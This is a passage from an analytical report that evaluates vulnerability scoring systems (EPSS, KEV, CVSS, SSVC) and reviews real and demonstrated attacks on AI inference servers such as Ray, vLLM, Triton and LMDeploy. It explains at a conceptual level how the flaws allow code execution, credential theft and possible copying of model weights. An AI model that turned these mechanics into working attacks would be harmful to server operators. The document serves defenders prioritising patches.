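| 4 | 2025 | Malware and endpoint sightings | 0.514 | May 2026 |
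| 5 | June 2026 | Better ranking, calibration and exploit-code data | 0.633 | May 2026 |

Version 1 of EPSS was simple enough to run in a spreadsheet. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) used logistic regression to predict exploitation within 12 months of disclosure. This method adds up a weight for each feature and converts the sum into a probability. With the paper's weights, a Microsoft flaw that allows code execution and has four references scores about 18% if no other listed feature applies. The score rises to about 49% once exploit code is public.

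The 12-month forecast was of limited use to teams deciding what to patch in the coming weeks, so version 2 switched to 30 days. It also moved scoring to a central service, which allowed a more complex model but meant users could no longer score flaws that were not yet public, as they could with the version 1 spreadsheet.

Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that version 5 scored 0.633 in the developers' own test on data from 4 May 2026, 23% higher than version 4's 0.514. A perfect ranking would score 1.0 and a random one about 0.025. The announcement does not name the metric, but its description fits the area under the precision-recall curve, which Jacobs and colleagues used for version 3. The curve plots efficiency against coverage as the threshold is lowered, and the area under it is roughly the average efficiency across all levels of coverage, not the percentage of predictions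 that are correct.

A random ranking's score equals the share of CVEs that attackers exploited, so 0.025 implies a share of about 2.5% in May 2026. The share was about 4% in the version 3 test. The fall from 0.779 to 0.633 does not show that version 5 is worse than version 3, because rarer events are harder to rank well and version 4 also changed what counted as a sighting. Versions 4 and 5 are comparable in this respect, since both ranked the same data. However, the announcement does not report coverage or efficiency at any threshold, so an operator cannot tell from it how many repairs the new version would avoid.

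Outsiders cannot easily repeat these tests because the sightings come partly from companies' private data. CERT/CC's main criticisms of version 2 included the opacity of the model and the origin of its data. Mell and Spring also had difficulty finding public exploitation data to test their own metric.

A new version can also change which vulnerabilities a threshold selects. Empirical Security's *EPSS*, a comparison of versions 3 and 4, attributes such a shift mainly to the added malware data and says the developers did not intend it. Something similar seems to have happened with version 5. The score history for one flaw, cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5213*, records a jump from 0.04% to 0.71% on 15 June 2026, the day of the release. An operator with a 0.5% threshold would have started treating the flaw as urgent even if nothing about it or its attackers had changed. It makes sense to recheck a threshold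 against the expected workload at each release.

### From 30 days to a year

A 30-day probability can look reassuringly small for a machine that will stay unpatched much longer. If p is the probability for each 30-day window, the probability of at least one sighting over n windows is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

A score of 5% over 12 windows gives 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46% over 360 days. The same formula applies to several flaws over one window. If fifty flaws each have a score of 1%, the probability that attackers will exploit at least one of them somewhere in the next 30 days is about 39%.

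The calculation over time assumes that p stays the same and that a month without exploitation doesn't change the probability for the next. The calculation for several flaws assumes that attacks on them are independent. Neither assumption is realistic, and the first can cause a large error. Suppose that 100 flaws have identical inputs in the model, and that attackers exploit the same five every month and never exploit the other 95. Each flaw correctly gets a score of 5%. The formula then gives each a 46% chance of exploitation within a year, but attackers exploit only 5% of them in that time.

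Nearly 8,000 CVEs had sightings in December 2022, about two thirds of all the CVEs that the sensors had recorded in six and a half years. Many flaws evidently stay under attack for a long time, so the formula probably overstates the long-term risk for a flaw with no sightings so far.

Mell and Spring apply similar arithmetic to the past. Their metric, Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV), estimates the probability that someone has already observed exploitation of a CVE. It replaces the constant p with the EPSS score recorded at the start of each 30-day window since the CVE's first score:

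LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ × w)

The factor w scales down the last window if it is incomplete. A 21-day window, for example, has a weight of 21/30, or 0.7.

Mell and Spring give the example of CVE-2023-1730, a flaw in a WordPress plugin called SupportCandy. Over 20 windows, its EPSS score started at zero, peaked at 0.16 in January 2024 and then stayed mostly around 0.05. Multiplying the probabilities of no exploitation in each window gives 0.30, so LEV is 0.70. LEV therefore estimates a 70% chance that exploitation has been observed, even though the EPSS score was never above 0.16. Mell and Spring suggest using LEV to find candidates missing from KEV lists and to correct low EPSS scores. Their combined rule assigns a score of 1 to any flaw in KEV and the higher of EPSS and LEV to the rest.

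Mell and Spring present LEV as a lower bound, arguing that EPSS scores are too low for flaws that attackers have already used. But exploitation tends to persist in the same flaws, which suggests that LEV could be too high. An EPSS score averages over similar flaws, including those under constant attack, so it may be too high for a flaw with little recorded exploitation, and LEV's formula compounds that error every month. Applied to all CVEs, LEV implies that about 39,900 had been exploited by January 2025, over three times the number that Jacobs and colleagues had counted by the end of 2022. Two more years of attacks and additional sources of sightings could explain part of the gap. Mell and Spring also warn that the older data contain more errors and that LEV's margin of error is unknown. For now, LEV is better suited to choosing which old flaws to review again than to setting deadlines.

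### Anthropic's rule

Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (10 April 2026) advises security teams to patch everything in KEV immediately, treat any KEV flaw reachable from a network as an emergency, and then patch every other flaw above a chosen EPSS threshold. The company expects AI models to find vast numbers of old flaws within 24 months and wants defenders to have a manageable queue.

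Putting KEV first follows the EPSS project's advice on confirmed exploitation. The threshold then applies to the many more flaws for which CISA has published no evidence of attacks.

Anthropic does not say what the threshold should be. An essay from the technical publisher O'Reilly suggests basing it on the team's capacity or its tolerance for risk, which can give very different thresholds. A team that can fix 200 flaws a month can sort its list by EPSS and set the threshold at the score of the 200th, but this does not limit the risk from the flaws left unfixed. A team that starts from risk decides what probability of exploitation is acceptable and finds the staff to fix everything above it. When many new CVEs arrive, the first team has to raise its threshold and leave open flaws it would previously have fixed, while the second has more work to do.

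The developers of EPSS endorse the rule but consider it incomplete. Empirical Security's *Anthropic Is Right About EPSS. That Still Leaves the Hard Part* notes that EPSS does not account for an organisation's assets, its existing protections or the risk that a fix will break something. The company benefits from this argument because it sells models trained on a customer's own environment, but the limitation is real. The O'Reilly essay compares an organisation that exposes a vulnerable function to the internet with one that runs it on an internal system accepting input from a single account. Both see the same EPSS score, although their risks differ greatly.

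Anthropic's page partly compensates for this by separately recommending that internet-facing applications be patched within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available, which takes exposure into account. It makes no similar adjustment for the value of what an internal machine holds.

### Does EPSS react too late?

CSO Online's *Anthropic bets on EPSS for the coming bug surge* (2026) quotes Ramy Houssaini, a senior executive at the internet security company Cloudflare, who calls EPSS outdated. He says it relies on "lagging, 30-day historical data" while AI has cut the time needed to exploit a flaw to minutes. He argues that organisations should move to real-time defence, which Cloudflare sells, instead of waiting for a score.

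Houssaini describes the data inaccurately. EPSS forecasts exploitation over the next thirty days, but version 3 was trained on a year of sightings, and its features change daily. His broader point is stronger, because a model trained on past attacks relies on future attackers choosing flaws in similar ways, and several of its most informative features appear only after a flaw has attracted attention. If attackers strike within hours of disclosure, a score that updates once a day may still be low when the attack begins. Hourly updates help only if exploit code or public discussion appears before the attack.

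*EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late*, by the vulnerability management software vendor Nucleus Security, tracked EPSS scores for six months of KEV additions. A single point, two days after listing, accounted for 54% of all the movement in the scores. The first three days accounted for 89% of the movement that followed a listing. Nucleus concludes that EPSS often confirms a threat instead of warning of it.

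This evidence is weaker than it looks. Where a KEV listing is an input to the model, as it was in version 3, the listing can raise the score. A flaw that already scored high weeks earlier would barely move on listing and add little to the total, even though its earlier score was a good warning. Measuring lateness properly requires knowing how many flaws scored above a useful threshold before the first attack. The figures do show that operators should not wait for EPSS to jump after CISA lists a flaw. Anthropic's rule already avoids this wait by putting KEV first.

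In the same CSO Online article, Michael Roytman, one of the original developers of EPSS, compares it to a weather forecast that helps people decide when to carry an umbrella. He was explaining the system, not replying directly to Houssaini. The comparison is a fair defence of using probabilities when nobody can fix everything, but it does not address the complaint about lag, because attackers, unlike the weather, can change their behaviour faster than the developers retrain the model. The project's description of EPSS as "pre-threat intelligence" is a better defence, since it limits the scores to flaws without evidence of attacks and leaves confirmed exploitation to KEV and other sources. Even so, attackers may exploit a newly disclosed flaw before EPSS or KEV reflects the threat. For an internet-facing gateway, it is safer to patch a serious new flaw quickly whatever its score, and to use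 EPSS mainly to rank the large backlog of other flaws.

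## How well the rankings find flaws that are later exploited

Independent researchers have tested EPSS, CVSS, SSVC and KEV on real vulnerabilities, and their results differ widely. Reported coverage for EPSS ranges from about 20% to 49%, while its developers found 82% for version 3 at a threshold of 0.088. Much of the gap arises because researchers counted different things as exploitation, recorded the scores at different times and let the rankings select different numbers of flaws.

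### Scores before a KEV listing

The best-known criticism of EPSS is *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025), which reports two tests. The first used 600 vulnerabilities that Microsoft disclosed in its monthly updates from April to July 2024, of which 13 were in KEV. Nine of the 13 had an EPSS score below 0.1, three had no score, and one scored between 0.7 and 0.8. CVSS gave 12 of the 13 a score of 7 or more, but it also scored more than half of all 600 vulnerabilities that high.

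This test used EPSS scores from a single day, 9 July 2024, when version 3 was in use. The April flaws had been public for three months by then, while Microsoft had only just disclosed the July ones. EPSS had not yet scored 142 of the 600 flaws. With only 13 exploited flaws and such uneven timing, this test is weak evidence about any of the scores.

The second test covered all 1,226 KEV entries of the time. For each one, the researchers took the highest EPSS score from before its KEV listing, using scores from the start of each month from May 2021 to December 2024. Only 244 flaws (19.9%) had reached 0.5 before CISA listed them, and 102 (8.3%) had reached 0.9. Another 275 (22.4%) had no score before their listing. The scores came from EPSS versions 1 to 3, so the result may not apply to versions 4 and 5.

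EPSS scores only published CVEs, so a flaw that CISA listed within days of publication could easily have no earlier score. Attackers probably exploited some of these flaws before disclosure. Without the 275 unscored entries, the share that reached 0.5 rises to 25.7%. Monthly scores can also miss a rise in the last weeks before a listing.

### Why a score below 0.5 can still be useful

Koscinski and colleagues conclude that EPSS "underperforms as a predictive tool". That conclusion treats 0.5 as the score at which a prediction begins to count, which makes little sense for an event as rare as exploitation. An invented example with 100,000 CVEs shows the problem:

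| EPSS score | CVEs | Exploited |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 100 | 60 |
| 0.02 | 9,900 | 198 |
| 0.0005 | 90,000 | 45 |
| Total | 100,000 | 303 |

The scores in this example are perfectly calibrated, since attackers exploit each group at exactly the predicted rate. Yet only 60 of the 303 exploited flaws (19.8%) scored above 0.5, almost the same share as in the KEV test. An operator who fixed every flaw with a score of 0.02 or more would fix a tenth of the CVEs and cover 258 of the 303 exploited flaws (85%).

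The 19.9% figure therefore does not show that EPSS fails, but a poor model that gave almost every flaw a low score could produce the same result. Ruling that out requires the scores of unexploited flaws, which the KEV test did not include. The developers' version 3 test gives a rough guide. Only 3.5% of all CVEs scored 0.36 or more on the test day, and fewer still must have reached 0.5. The 19.9% figure is therefore probably well above chance, although taking the highest score over many months favours EPSS in this comparison.

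In the KEV test, an operator who waited for a score of 0.5 before acting would have had no alert for about 80% of the flaws before CISA listed them.

### Giving each ranking the same number of places

Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, compared CVSS with version 4 of EPSS by using each to select exactly 5% of the same CVEs. They reconstructed both scores as they stood 30 days after each CVE's publication and removed flaws that were already in KEV. They then counted how many of the selected flaws CISA added to KEV over the next 180 days.

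| | Published 17 March to December 2025 | Published January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CVEs ranked | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Places for each ranking | 1,919 | 758 |
| Later added to KEV | 40 | 11 |
| Found by EPSS | 16 | 3 |
| Found by CVSS | 5 | 4 |
| Range for CVSS with other tie-breaks | 3 to 9 | 1 to 5 |
| Found by neither | 21 | 6 |

A random 5% of the CVEs would have included about two of the 40 flaws in 2025, so EPSS did eight times as well as chance. Even so, only one in 120 of the flaws it selected later entered KEV, because just 0.10% of all the CVEs in the 2025 group were added during the test period.

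The range for CVSS comes from ties. In the 2026 group, 169 CVEs scored above 9.8, which left 589 places for the 1,434 CVEs that scored exactly 9.8. The researchers gave these places to the CVEs published earliest. Of the flaws that were later listed, one scored above 9.8 and four scored exactly 9.8. Three of those four were published early enough to get a place, so the ranking found four flaws in total. Choosing at random from the tied CVEs would have found about 2.6 on average (1 + 4 × 589 ÷ 1,434).

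The CVSS lead of four to three in 2026 therefore depends on an arbitrary tie-break. The EPSS lead in 2025 does not, since even the most favourable choice among the tied CVEs would have raised the CVSS count only to nine. EPSS scores are much finer, and at most seven CVEs tied at the EPSS cutoff. The 2025 result also rests on more cases: 17 flaws were found by only one of the two rankings that year, 14 of them by EPSS. The 2026 group had three such flaws, too few to favour either score.

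The CVSS result also depended on who assigned the scores. With only NIST's scores, CVSS found one flaw instead of five in 2025 and none instead of four in 2026. An operator who relies only on NIST's scores could therefore do much worse than the table suggests, especially now that NIST assesses fewer CVEs.

Scores can change soon after a flaw is published, as they did for CVE-2025-68613. A week after publication, it had a CVSS score of 9.9 from a provider other than NIST and an EPSS score of only 0.035, yet it was in the top 5% of both rankings. By day 30, NIST's score of 8.8 had taken precedence and the flaw was no longer in the CVSS top 5%, while its EPSS score had risen to 0.638. CISA listed it in March 2026.

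Fixing more flaws brought limited gains. In 2025, doubling the budget from 5% to 10% raised the number of later-exploited flaws on the EPSS list from 16 to 20. Fixing everything on both the EPSS and CVSS 5% lists would have required 3,570 repairs and covered 19. For an operator with spare capacity, adding the CVSS list was about as productive as going further down the EPSS list.

The 30-day wait also excludes the most urgent cases. By day 30, CISA had listed 92 flaws from the 2025 group in KEV, more than twice the 40 counted in the test. When Martinuz and Ceravolo used scores taken after seven days, EPSS found 23 of 60 later-listed flaws and CVSS found 14, though 70 flaws were already in KEV by then. These results support using EPSS to order a backlog, but they provide little evidence about the first days after disclosure.

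### Disagreement and circular tests

The scores often select different flaws. Only 268 CVEs appeared on both 5% lists in 2025. Koscinski and colleagues compared CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and the Exploitability Index, an academic score, on the Microsoft sample. Only five CVEs were in the top 100 of all four.

*When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar disagreement on a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power-grid network that attackers disrupted in 2015. The dataset contained 592 CVEs, and the main analysis used the 113 with both older and newer CVSS scores. The EPSS scores, apparently from version 4, had a rank correlation of 0.77 with IronMiner, a proprietary threat score from the defence company Lockheed Martin. A correlation of 1 would mean an identical order. EPSS and IronMiner each had only moderate correlations with CVSS. SSVC separated the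 flaws least, placing 621 of 659 records in its least urgent category, Track.

This study did not check which flaws attackers later exploited, so it cannot show which score was right. The scoring systems measure different things, so some disagreement between them is expected.

The paper also reports that IronMiner correctly identified 87.3% of high-threat flaws in KEV. Lockheed Martin fitted the score to predict whether a CVE is in KEV. Unless the company excluded the test flaws from the fitting data, the figure partly measures how well IronMiner reproduces the labels used to fit it. Three of the paper's six authors work for Lockheed Martin.

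The SSVC results in the Microsoft test have a similar problem. The analysts marked exploitation as "active" for every flaw in KEV, and the study then examined how SSVC rated those same flaws. With medium mission impact, all eight CVEs in the most urgent category were in KEV, but this apparent accuracy comes from using KEV status as an input. Any test of CISA's new deadlines against KEV would have the same problem, since KEV status helps to set those deadlines. Neither study shows how well SSVC identifies flaws before their exploitation is known.

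### Using only the evidence available at the time

In *ThreatLens*, Motamedi Sedeh, Shahrivar and colleagues (2026) tested how highly their models ranked the flaws that CISA would add to KEV within 30 days. They designed the test to prevent leakage, which occurs when a ranking uses information that nobody had when the decision was due. For each of 233 weeks between October 2021 and March 2026, they assembled CVE descriptions, CVSS and EPSS scores, GitHub security advisories and public exploits, and tried to exclude anything that appeared later. They trained the models on earlier weeks and tested them on later ones, with no CVE in both sets.

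The best ThreatLens model, a logistic regression, placed 80.0% of the future KEV entries in its weekly top 20, compared with 24.7% for EPSS and 19.3% for CVSS. In a weekly top 50, the model reached 95.9%, while CVSS (42.4%) overtook EPSS (36.9%). The held-out examples discussed in the paper date from November 2025 and February 2026, when version 4 of EPSS was in use. Removing EPSS from the model's inputs lowered its top-20 result only slightly, to 77.3%, so most of the useful information was also available from the other inputs.

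The researchers ranked a sample of CVEs each week. They kept all the future KEV entries and sampled 50 other CVEs for each one, so the median weekly pool contained 10 future entries and 500 others. If eight of the 10 reach the top 20, the remaining 12 places go to 2.4% of the 500 others. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and Gadyatskaya, 2026) reports 332,207 CVEs in February 2026, and 2.4% of that total is about 8,000. An analyst who ranked all of them might therefore have to review thousands of flaws, rather than 20, to find the same 80% of future KEV entries.

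The comparison between rankings is less affected, because all of them were tested on the same pools. It still favours ThreatLens, which was trained to predict KEV entries, whereas EPSS predicts exploitation detected by sensors. The advantage also shrank on a broader set of 1,264 KEV flaws from the whole period. The logistic regression placed 55.5% of these in its top 50 at some point before they were listed, compared with 30.1% for EPSS.

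Some leakage may remain. The researchers did not reconstruct past versions of NIST's records, although removing the CVSS data made almost no difference to the top-20 result. Their use of Metasploit, the exploit toolkit, is a more serious concern. They dated its exploits by when the flaw became public, so an exploit written after the first attacks could count as earlier evidence. The paper's tests of individual inputs never remove the exploit data, so the size of this effect is unknown.

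### Chaining KEV, EPSS and CVSS

Shimizu and Hashimoto (2025), in *Vulnerability Management Chaining*, propose a rule that marks a flaw as urgent if its CVSS score is at least 7 and it is either in KEV or has an EPSS score of at least 0.088. They tested the rule with version 3 of EPSS on 28,377 CVEs published between April 2022 and April 2023. Security vendors publicly reported attacks on 90 of these flaws, and the rule marked 85.6% of them as urgent.

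A different figure appears in Alam (2026), in *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness*, which cites a later version of the same work for a true-positive rate of 48.89% at an EPSS threshold of 0.088. True-positive rate is another name for coverage, so the two figures seem to conflict. The results for each part of the rule explain the difference:

| Rule | Exploited flaws found (of 90) | Coverage | Efficiency |
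|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or more | 81 | 90.0% | 0.5% |
| KEV | 78 | 86.7% | 74.3% |
| EPSS of 0.088 or more | 44 | 48.9% | 4.9% |
| Full chain | 77 | 85.6% | 9.1% |

EPSS alone covered 44 of the 90 flaws (48.89%). The whole chain covered 85.6%, mostly because of KEV, so it is wrong to quote that figure as the coverage of EPSS at a threshold of 0.088.

KEV alone also did better than the chain, finding one more exploited flaw while selecting about 105 CVEs instead of about 850. Adding EPSS to KEV found seven more exploited flaws, but the CVSS condition then removed eight. Shimizu and Hashimoto acknowledge that two of those eight may have deserved urgent repair. KEV lists flaws that attackers already use, so deferring one because its CVSS score is below 7 defeats much of the purpose of consulting the list.

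Only KEV found 41 of the exploited flaws, and only EPSS found another seven. The paper claims that the combination finds 48 exploited flaws that neither captures individually, but one of the two had captured each of them. An operator who already followed KEV would have found seven more exploited flaws by adding EPSS.

All of these results use the EPSS scores and KEV entries of 30 April 2023, the last day of the study period. A flaw that CISA listed months after attackers first used it would therefore still count as found. The test measures how well each source identifies exploitation that is already known, not how many of the 90 flaws an operator could have fixed before the attacks.

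### What counts as exploitation

The designs of the four tests that report coverage for EPSS differ in every column of this table:

| Test | EPSS version | When scores were recorded | Counted as exploited | Selection | EPSS coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koscinski and colleagues | 1 to 3 | Monthly, before listing | KEV entries | Score of 0.5 or more | 19.9% |
| Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2025 group | 4 | 30 days after publication | KEV entry in next 180 days | Top 5% | 40.0% |
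| Motamedi Sedeh and colleagues | Probably 4 | Weekly, before listing | KEV entry in next 30 days | Top 20 of a sampled pool | 24.7% |
| Shimizu and Hashimoto | 3 | End of study period | Vendor reports | Score of 0.088 or more | 48.9% |

The second test is closest to an operator's situation because it uses the scores available at the time, a fixed amount of work and nearly all newly published CVEs. But it measures whether a CVE is added to KEV within 180 days, while EPSS predicts whether exploitation will be observed within 30 days.

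Measured coverage can depend more on what counts as evidence of exploitation than on which score is tested. With the same EPSS version and threshold, the EPSS developers reported 82% coverage against sensor sightings, while Shimizu and Hashimoto found 48.9% against vendor reports. KEV's coverage rose from 5.9% against sensor sightings to 86.7% against vendor reports. Each source does best when tested against evidence similar to its own. Vendor reports describe far fewer attacks than the sensors record, and CISA uses similar reports to decide what to list in KEV.

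KEV is also incomplete. In February 2026 it contained 1,513 CVEs, while VulnCheck's list contained 4,599, according to Akhoundali and colleagues. A test based on KEV treats the roughly 3,000 others as unexploited and counts any that EPSS selects as errors. The listing date only roughly indicates when attacks began, since CISA mostly updates the catalogue on US working days and may learn of an attack late. A score recorded before a listing can therefore already reflect public signs of exploitation.

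Laboratory tests can show whether a flaw is exploitable without relying on attack reports, but they don't show whether attackers will exploit it. In *FORGE*, Shaikh (2026) used AI agents to attack small applications built around 603 known flaws, and the agents succeeded about 68% of the time in nearly every band of EPSS scores. Attackers exploit only some of the flaws they could, and EPSS tries to predict which ones.

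If the sensors miss an attack on an internal GPU host and nobody reports it, none of these sources is likely to record it. Every test of later exploitation described here would count a flaw used only in such attacks as unexploited.

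## The exploitation record of inference servers

Criminals have repeatedly broken into clusters running Ray, a framework that spreads AI work across many machines. In April 2026, someone attacked a decoy running LMDeploy, an inference server for text and image models, within a day of a flaw in the software appearing in GitHub's main advisory database. For the best-known flaws in vLLM and NVIDIA Triton, the only public evidence of exploitation is researchers' demonstrations. None of these cases includes proof that an attacker copied a model's weights, although intruders controlled machines that held them.

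The difference between an attack and a demonstration matters for ranking because KEV and EPSS both depend on evidence of attacks.

### One mistake in several inference servers

Programs often exchange data as a stream of bytes, which the receiving program turns back into usable objects in a step called deserialisation. Python's built-in tool for this, pickle, can run code contained in the data, so a program that uses pickle on messages from strangers lets them take control of it.

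In 2024 Oligo Security, which sells software for detecting attacks on running applications, found this mistake in Meta's Llama Stack, a framework for running language models. Llama Stack applied pickle to network messages without checking who had sent them. Oligo then found nearly identical code in other inference servers, because developers had copied it between projects. The vulnerable file in SGLang, a competitor of vLLM, begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM". All the projects received the messages through the ZeroMQ library, and Oligo named the pattern ShadowMQ.

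Two projects still had no complete repair when Oligo published its findings in November 2025:

| Project | CVE | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | October 2024: a safe data format replaced pickle |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | May 2025: a newer engine without the flaw became the default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | May 2025: the server began checking that messages were authentic |
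| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | June 2025: a safe data format replaced pickle |
| SGLang | None | Incomplete |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None | None |

Oligo demonstrated the attack on TensorRT-LLM and Modular Max but reported no real-world attacks. It also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some of them on production inference servers. That count is a poor estimate of how many servers were vulnerable, because ZeroMQ has many other uses and is safe if the receiving program handles messages properly.

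Rankings list this one mistake as four unrelated CVEs and omit the two affected projects that have no CVE. Even the original flaw is hard to rank, because The Hacker News (2025) gives it two CVSS scores, 6.3 and 9.3, on either side of the usual threshold of 7. An operator running SGLang would have learned more from vLLM's CVE than from waiting for one about SGLang. When a serious flaw appears in one inference server, it is worth checking whether the others share the code.

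### Error messages that helped attackers

The most serious published attack on Triton combines three flaws, none of which gives full control alone. *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, by Wiz, the cloud security company that found the flaws, explains that one of Triton's error messages disclosed the name of a memory area that the server uses internally. Triton also lets clients specify a memory area for exchanging data quickly, but it did not check whether that area was one of its own. An outsider without an account could therefore read and alter the server's internal data, then take over the server and steal its models.

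TechRadar's *Security flaws in key Nvidia enterprise tool* gives the three CVSS scores as 8.1, 7.5 and 5.9. All are below 9, the start of CVSS's "critical" band, so an operator who reserves emergency repairs for critical flaws would have treated flaws that allow a full takeover as routine. A single update, version 25.07, fixes all three.

Wiz told NVIDIA about the chain on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA released the patch and the CVEs on 4 August, 81 days later. That month Nir Ohfeld, one of the Wiz researchers, said there was no evidence that anyone was exploiting the flaws (Dataconomy, 2025). His statement covers only the first days after disclosure, and Wiz had withheld the final technical details to make attacks harder.

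CVE-2026-22778, a vLLM flaw published on 2 February 2026, also involves an error message. Operating systems place a program's data at random memory addresses so that attackers cannot predict where it is. When vLLM received an invalid image, it returned an error containing one of those addresses. According to NVD, NIST's vulnerability database, this cut the number of guesses an attacker needed from four billion to about eight.

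The second half of the attack uses a third-party media decoder. vLLM processes video with OpenCV, a widely used image library that includes its own copy of the FFmpeg library. OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* explains that FFmpeg's JPEG2000 decoder could write more data than its allocated memory could hold. With the leaked address, an attacker could use this overflow to run commands on the server by submitting a malicious video link. OX Security reports no attacks.

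Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the flaw as critical because an attacker needs neither an account nor any action by a user. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) gives it a CVSS score of 9.8 and adds that setting vLLM's access key does not prevent the attack, since one route to the vulnerable code works without the key.

However, the flaw affects only servers that run a video model. A company that serves a text model with the same version of vLLM is not at risk from it, but a scanner that checks only version numbers would give that company the same 9.8 score as one that serves a video model. Updating to version 0.14.1 fixes the problem, and an operator who needs time to test the update can disable video input in the meantime.

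### The attack on LMDeploy

LMDeploy had a server-side request forgery flaw, CVE-2026-33626, which let an outsider make the server send requests to addresses the outsider chose, including internal ones. The flaw existed because LMDeploy fetched images from any web address in a customer's request without checking whether the address was internal. Igor Stepansky of Orca Security discovered the flaw, which an attacker could use to steal cloud credentials or explore the internal network (The Hacker News, 2026).

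Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reports the first known attempt to exploit it. Sysdig, a cloud security company, set up a decoy server with a vulnerable version of LMDeploy shortly after the advisory came out. The events, in universal time, were:

- 18 April 2026, 15:09: LMDeploy's developers publish an advisory on the project's own GitHub page.
- 20 April, 21:16: the CVE appears in NVD.
- 21 April, 15:04: the advisory appears in GitHub's main database.
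- 22 April, 03:35: someone attacks the decoy.

The widely quoted interval of 12 hours and 31 minutes starts from the third event. Sysdig chose that starting point because advisories on individual project pages are hard to search for. The attacker took about three and a half days from the first advisory. Both intervals are far too short for an operator who patches monthly.

The attacker made ten requests in eight minutes. They tried to obtain the server's cloud credentials, looked for databases on the internal network and called a management function that can disconnect parts of an LMDeploy cluster. That function required no login by default, a weakness separate from the image flaw. Because the target was a decoy, the case proves that someone tried to exploit LMDeploy but not that any real operator lost data.

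Request forgery doesn't let an attacker run programs on the server, so the attacker can't use it to copy weights directly from GPU memory. The stolen credentials are the greater danger. Sysdig says that machines running image models often have broad cloud permissions, including access to the storage that holds the models. An attacker with those permissions could download the weights from that storage without accessing the inference server again.

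The LMDeploy flaw was not in KEV when Sysdig wrote its report, on the day of the attack. It appears to have met the conditions for listing from that day, because CISA accepts attempts against honeypots as evidence of exploitation and an update, version 0.12.3, was available. EPSS had little data on the flaw before the attack, since no exploit code was public. Sysdig believes the attacker worked from the advisory, which named the vulnerable file and the missing check.

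### Models that carry an attack

Attackers can also target an inference server through the model it loads. In June 2026 NVD published a record of a vLLM flaw that could let a malicious model on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, run code on the server. vLLM's developers had written a security check as an "assert", a Python statement meant for finding programming errors. Python skips these statements in optimised mode, so an operator who turned that mode on to save time also turned off the check. Version 0.22.0 fixes the flaw, and the NVD record contains no reports of attacks.

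The risk depends mostly on whose models the operator loads. A company that serves only its own model can refuse all others, but a hosting service that runs customers' models has to load files from strangers. An attacker on such a service might reach the weights of other customers' models on the same machine. The flaw's position in a ranking doesn't depend on which models the operator loads or whether it uses optimised mode.

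### Ray and the dispute over authentication

Ray has the longest record of real attacks. Its management interface accepts programs and runs them across the cluster, but by default it does not check who submitted them. In late 2023 security researchers reported this as one of five flaws in Ray, and it became CVE-2023-48022, with a CVSS score of 9.8. Anyscale, which maintains Ray, fixed the other four and disputed this one. It called the lack of authentication "a long-standing design decision", according to TechRadar's *Ray framework flaw exploited for hackers to breach servers*, and said users should run Ray only on a closely controlled network.

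In March 2024 Oligo Security reported that attackers had compromised thousands of Ray servers on the open internet. The oldest remote-control session it found dated from 5 September 2023, apparently before the flaw became public. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack campaigns, also gives September 2023 as the starting month. The attackers mainly used the GPUs to mine cryptocurrency, but they also stole password files, and the compromised machines exposed credentials for databases and cloud accounts. Oligo warned that they could have stolen models too.

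New groups continued the attacks. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign that may have begun in September 2024 and was still active in November 2025. Its operators took database passwords and used each captured cluster to look for others. Some machines held model weights, and one gave access to a 240-gigabyte archive of a company's source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz say the attackers could have stolen these files but do not show that they did. Miners have little use for weights, but another attacker with the same access could have copied them.

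Researchers at Oligo counted more than 200,000 Ray servers on the open internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. The newer count includes honeypots and servers not confirmed to be vulnerable, so it is best read as an upper limit on the number of vulnerable servers.

Anyscale is right that outsiders cannot submit programs to a cluster they cannot reach. But according to Oligo, Ray's own Kubernetes guide encouraged users to open the management dashboard on all network interfaces, which can expose it to the internet.

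Keeping Ray off the internet did not always protect it from a second flaw, CVE-2025-62593, published on 26 November 2025. The flaw affects developers who run Ray on their own computers. A malicious website or advertisement could use the developer's browser to reach Ray from inside the network and make it run code. Ray tried to block requests from browsers by checking how the sender identified itself, but websites could change that identification in Firefox and Safari. GCVE's *GHSA-Q279-JHRF-CC6V* (2025), a copy of the original advisory, attributes the flaw to the continued refusal of Ray's maintainers to require authentication.

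CISA added the Ray flaw to KEV on 17 August 2026, confirming that attackers had exploited it, and gave federal agencies until 20 August to fix it or stop using Ray, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*. The fix, Ray 2.52.0, had been available since November 2025.

### What the rankings showed before the Ray listing

The rankings of CVE-2025-62593 differed during the nearly nine months before its listing. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) gives a CVSS score of 9.4 and an EPSS score below 1%. MITRE's *CVE-2025-62593*, the official record, contains CISA's SSVC assessment from 28 November 2025, two days after disclosure. CISA recorded that a demonstration exploit existed, that attackers could not reliably automate the attack and that its technical impact was total.

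CraftedSignal's *Active Exploitation of Code Injection Vulnerability in Ray* (2026) shows an EPSS score of 0.37% and a KEV status of "no", so the score probably dates from shortly before the listing. The score is less than a twentieth of 8.8%, the lower of the two thresholds in the EPSS developers' test of version 3. An operator who combined KEV with that threshold would have had no reason to hurry until 17 August. The federal deadlines would have been somewhat better, since they would have required a fix within 14 days on a publicly exposed server, but they would have allowed a fix on a developer's laptop to wait until its next upgrade.

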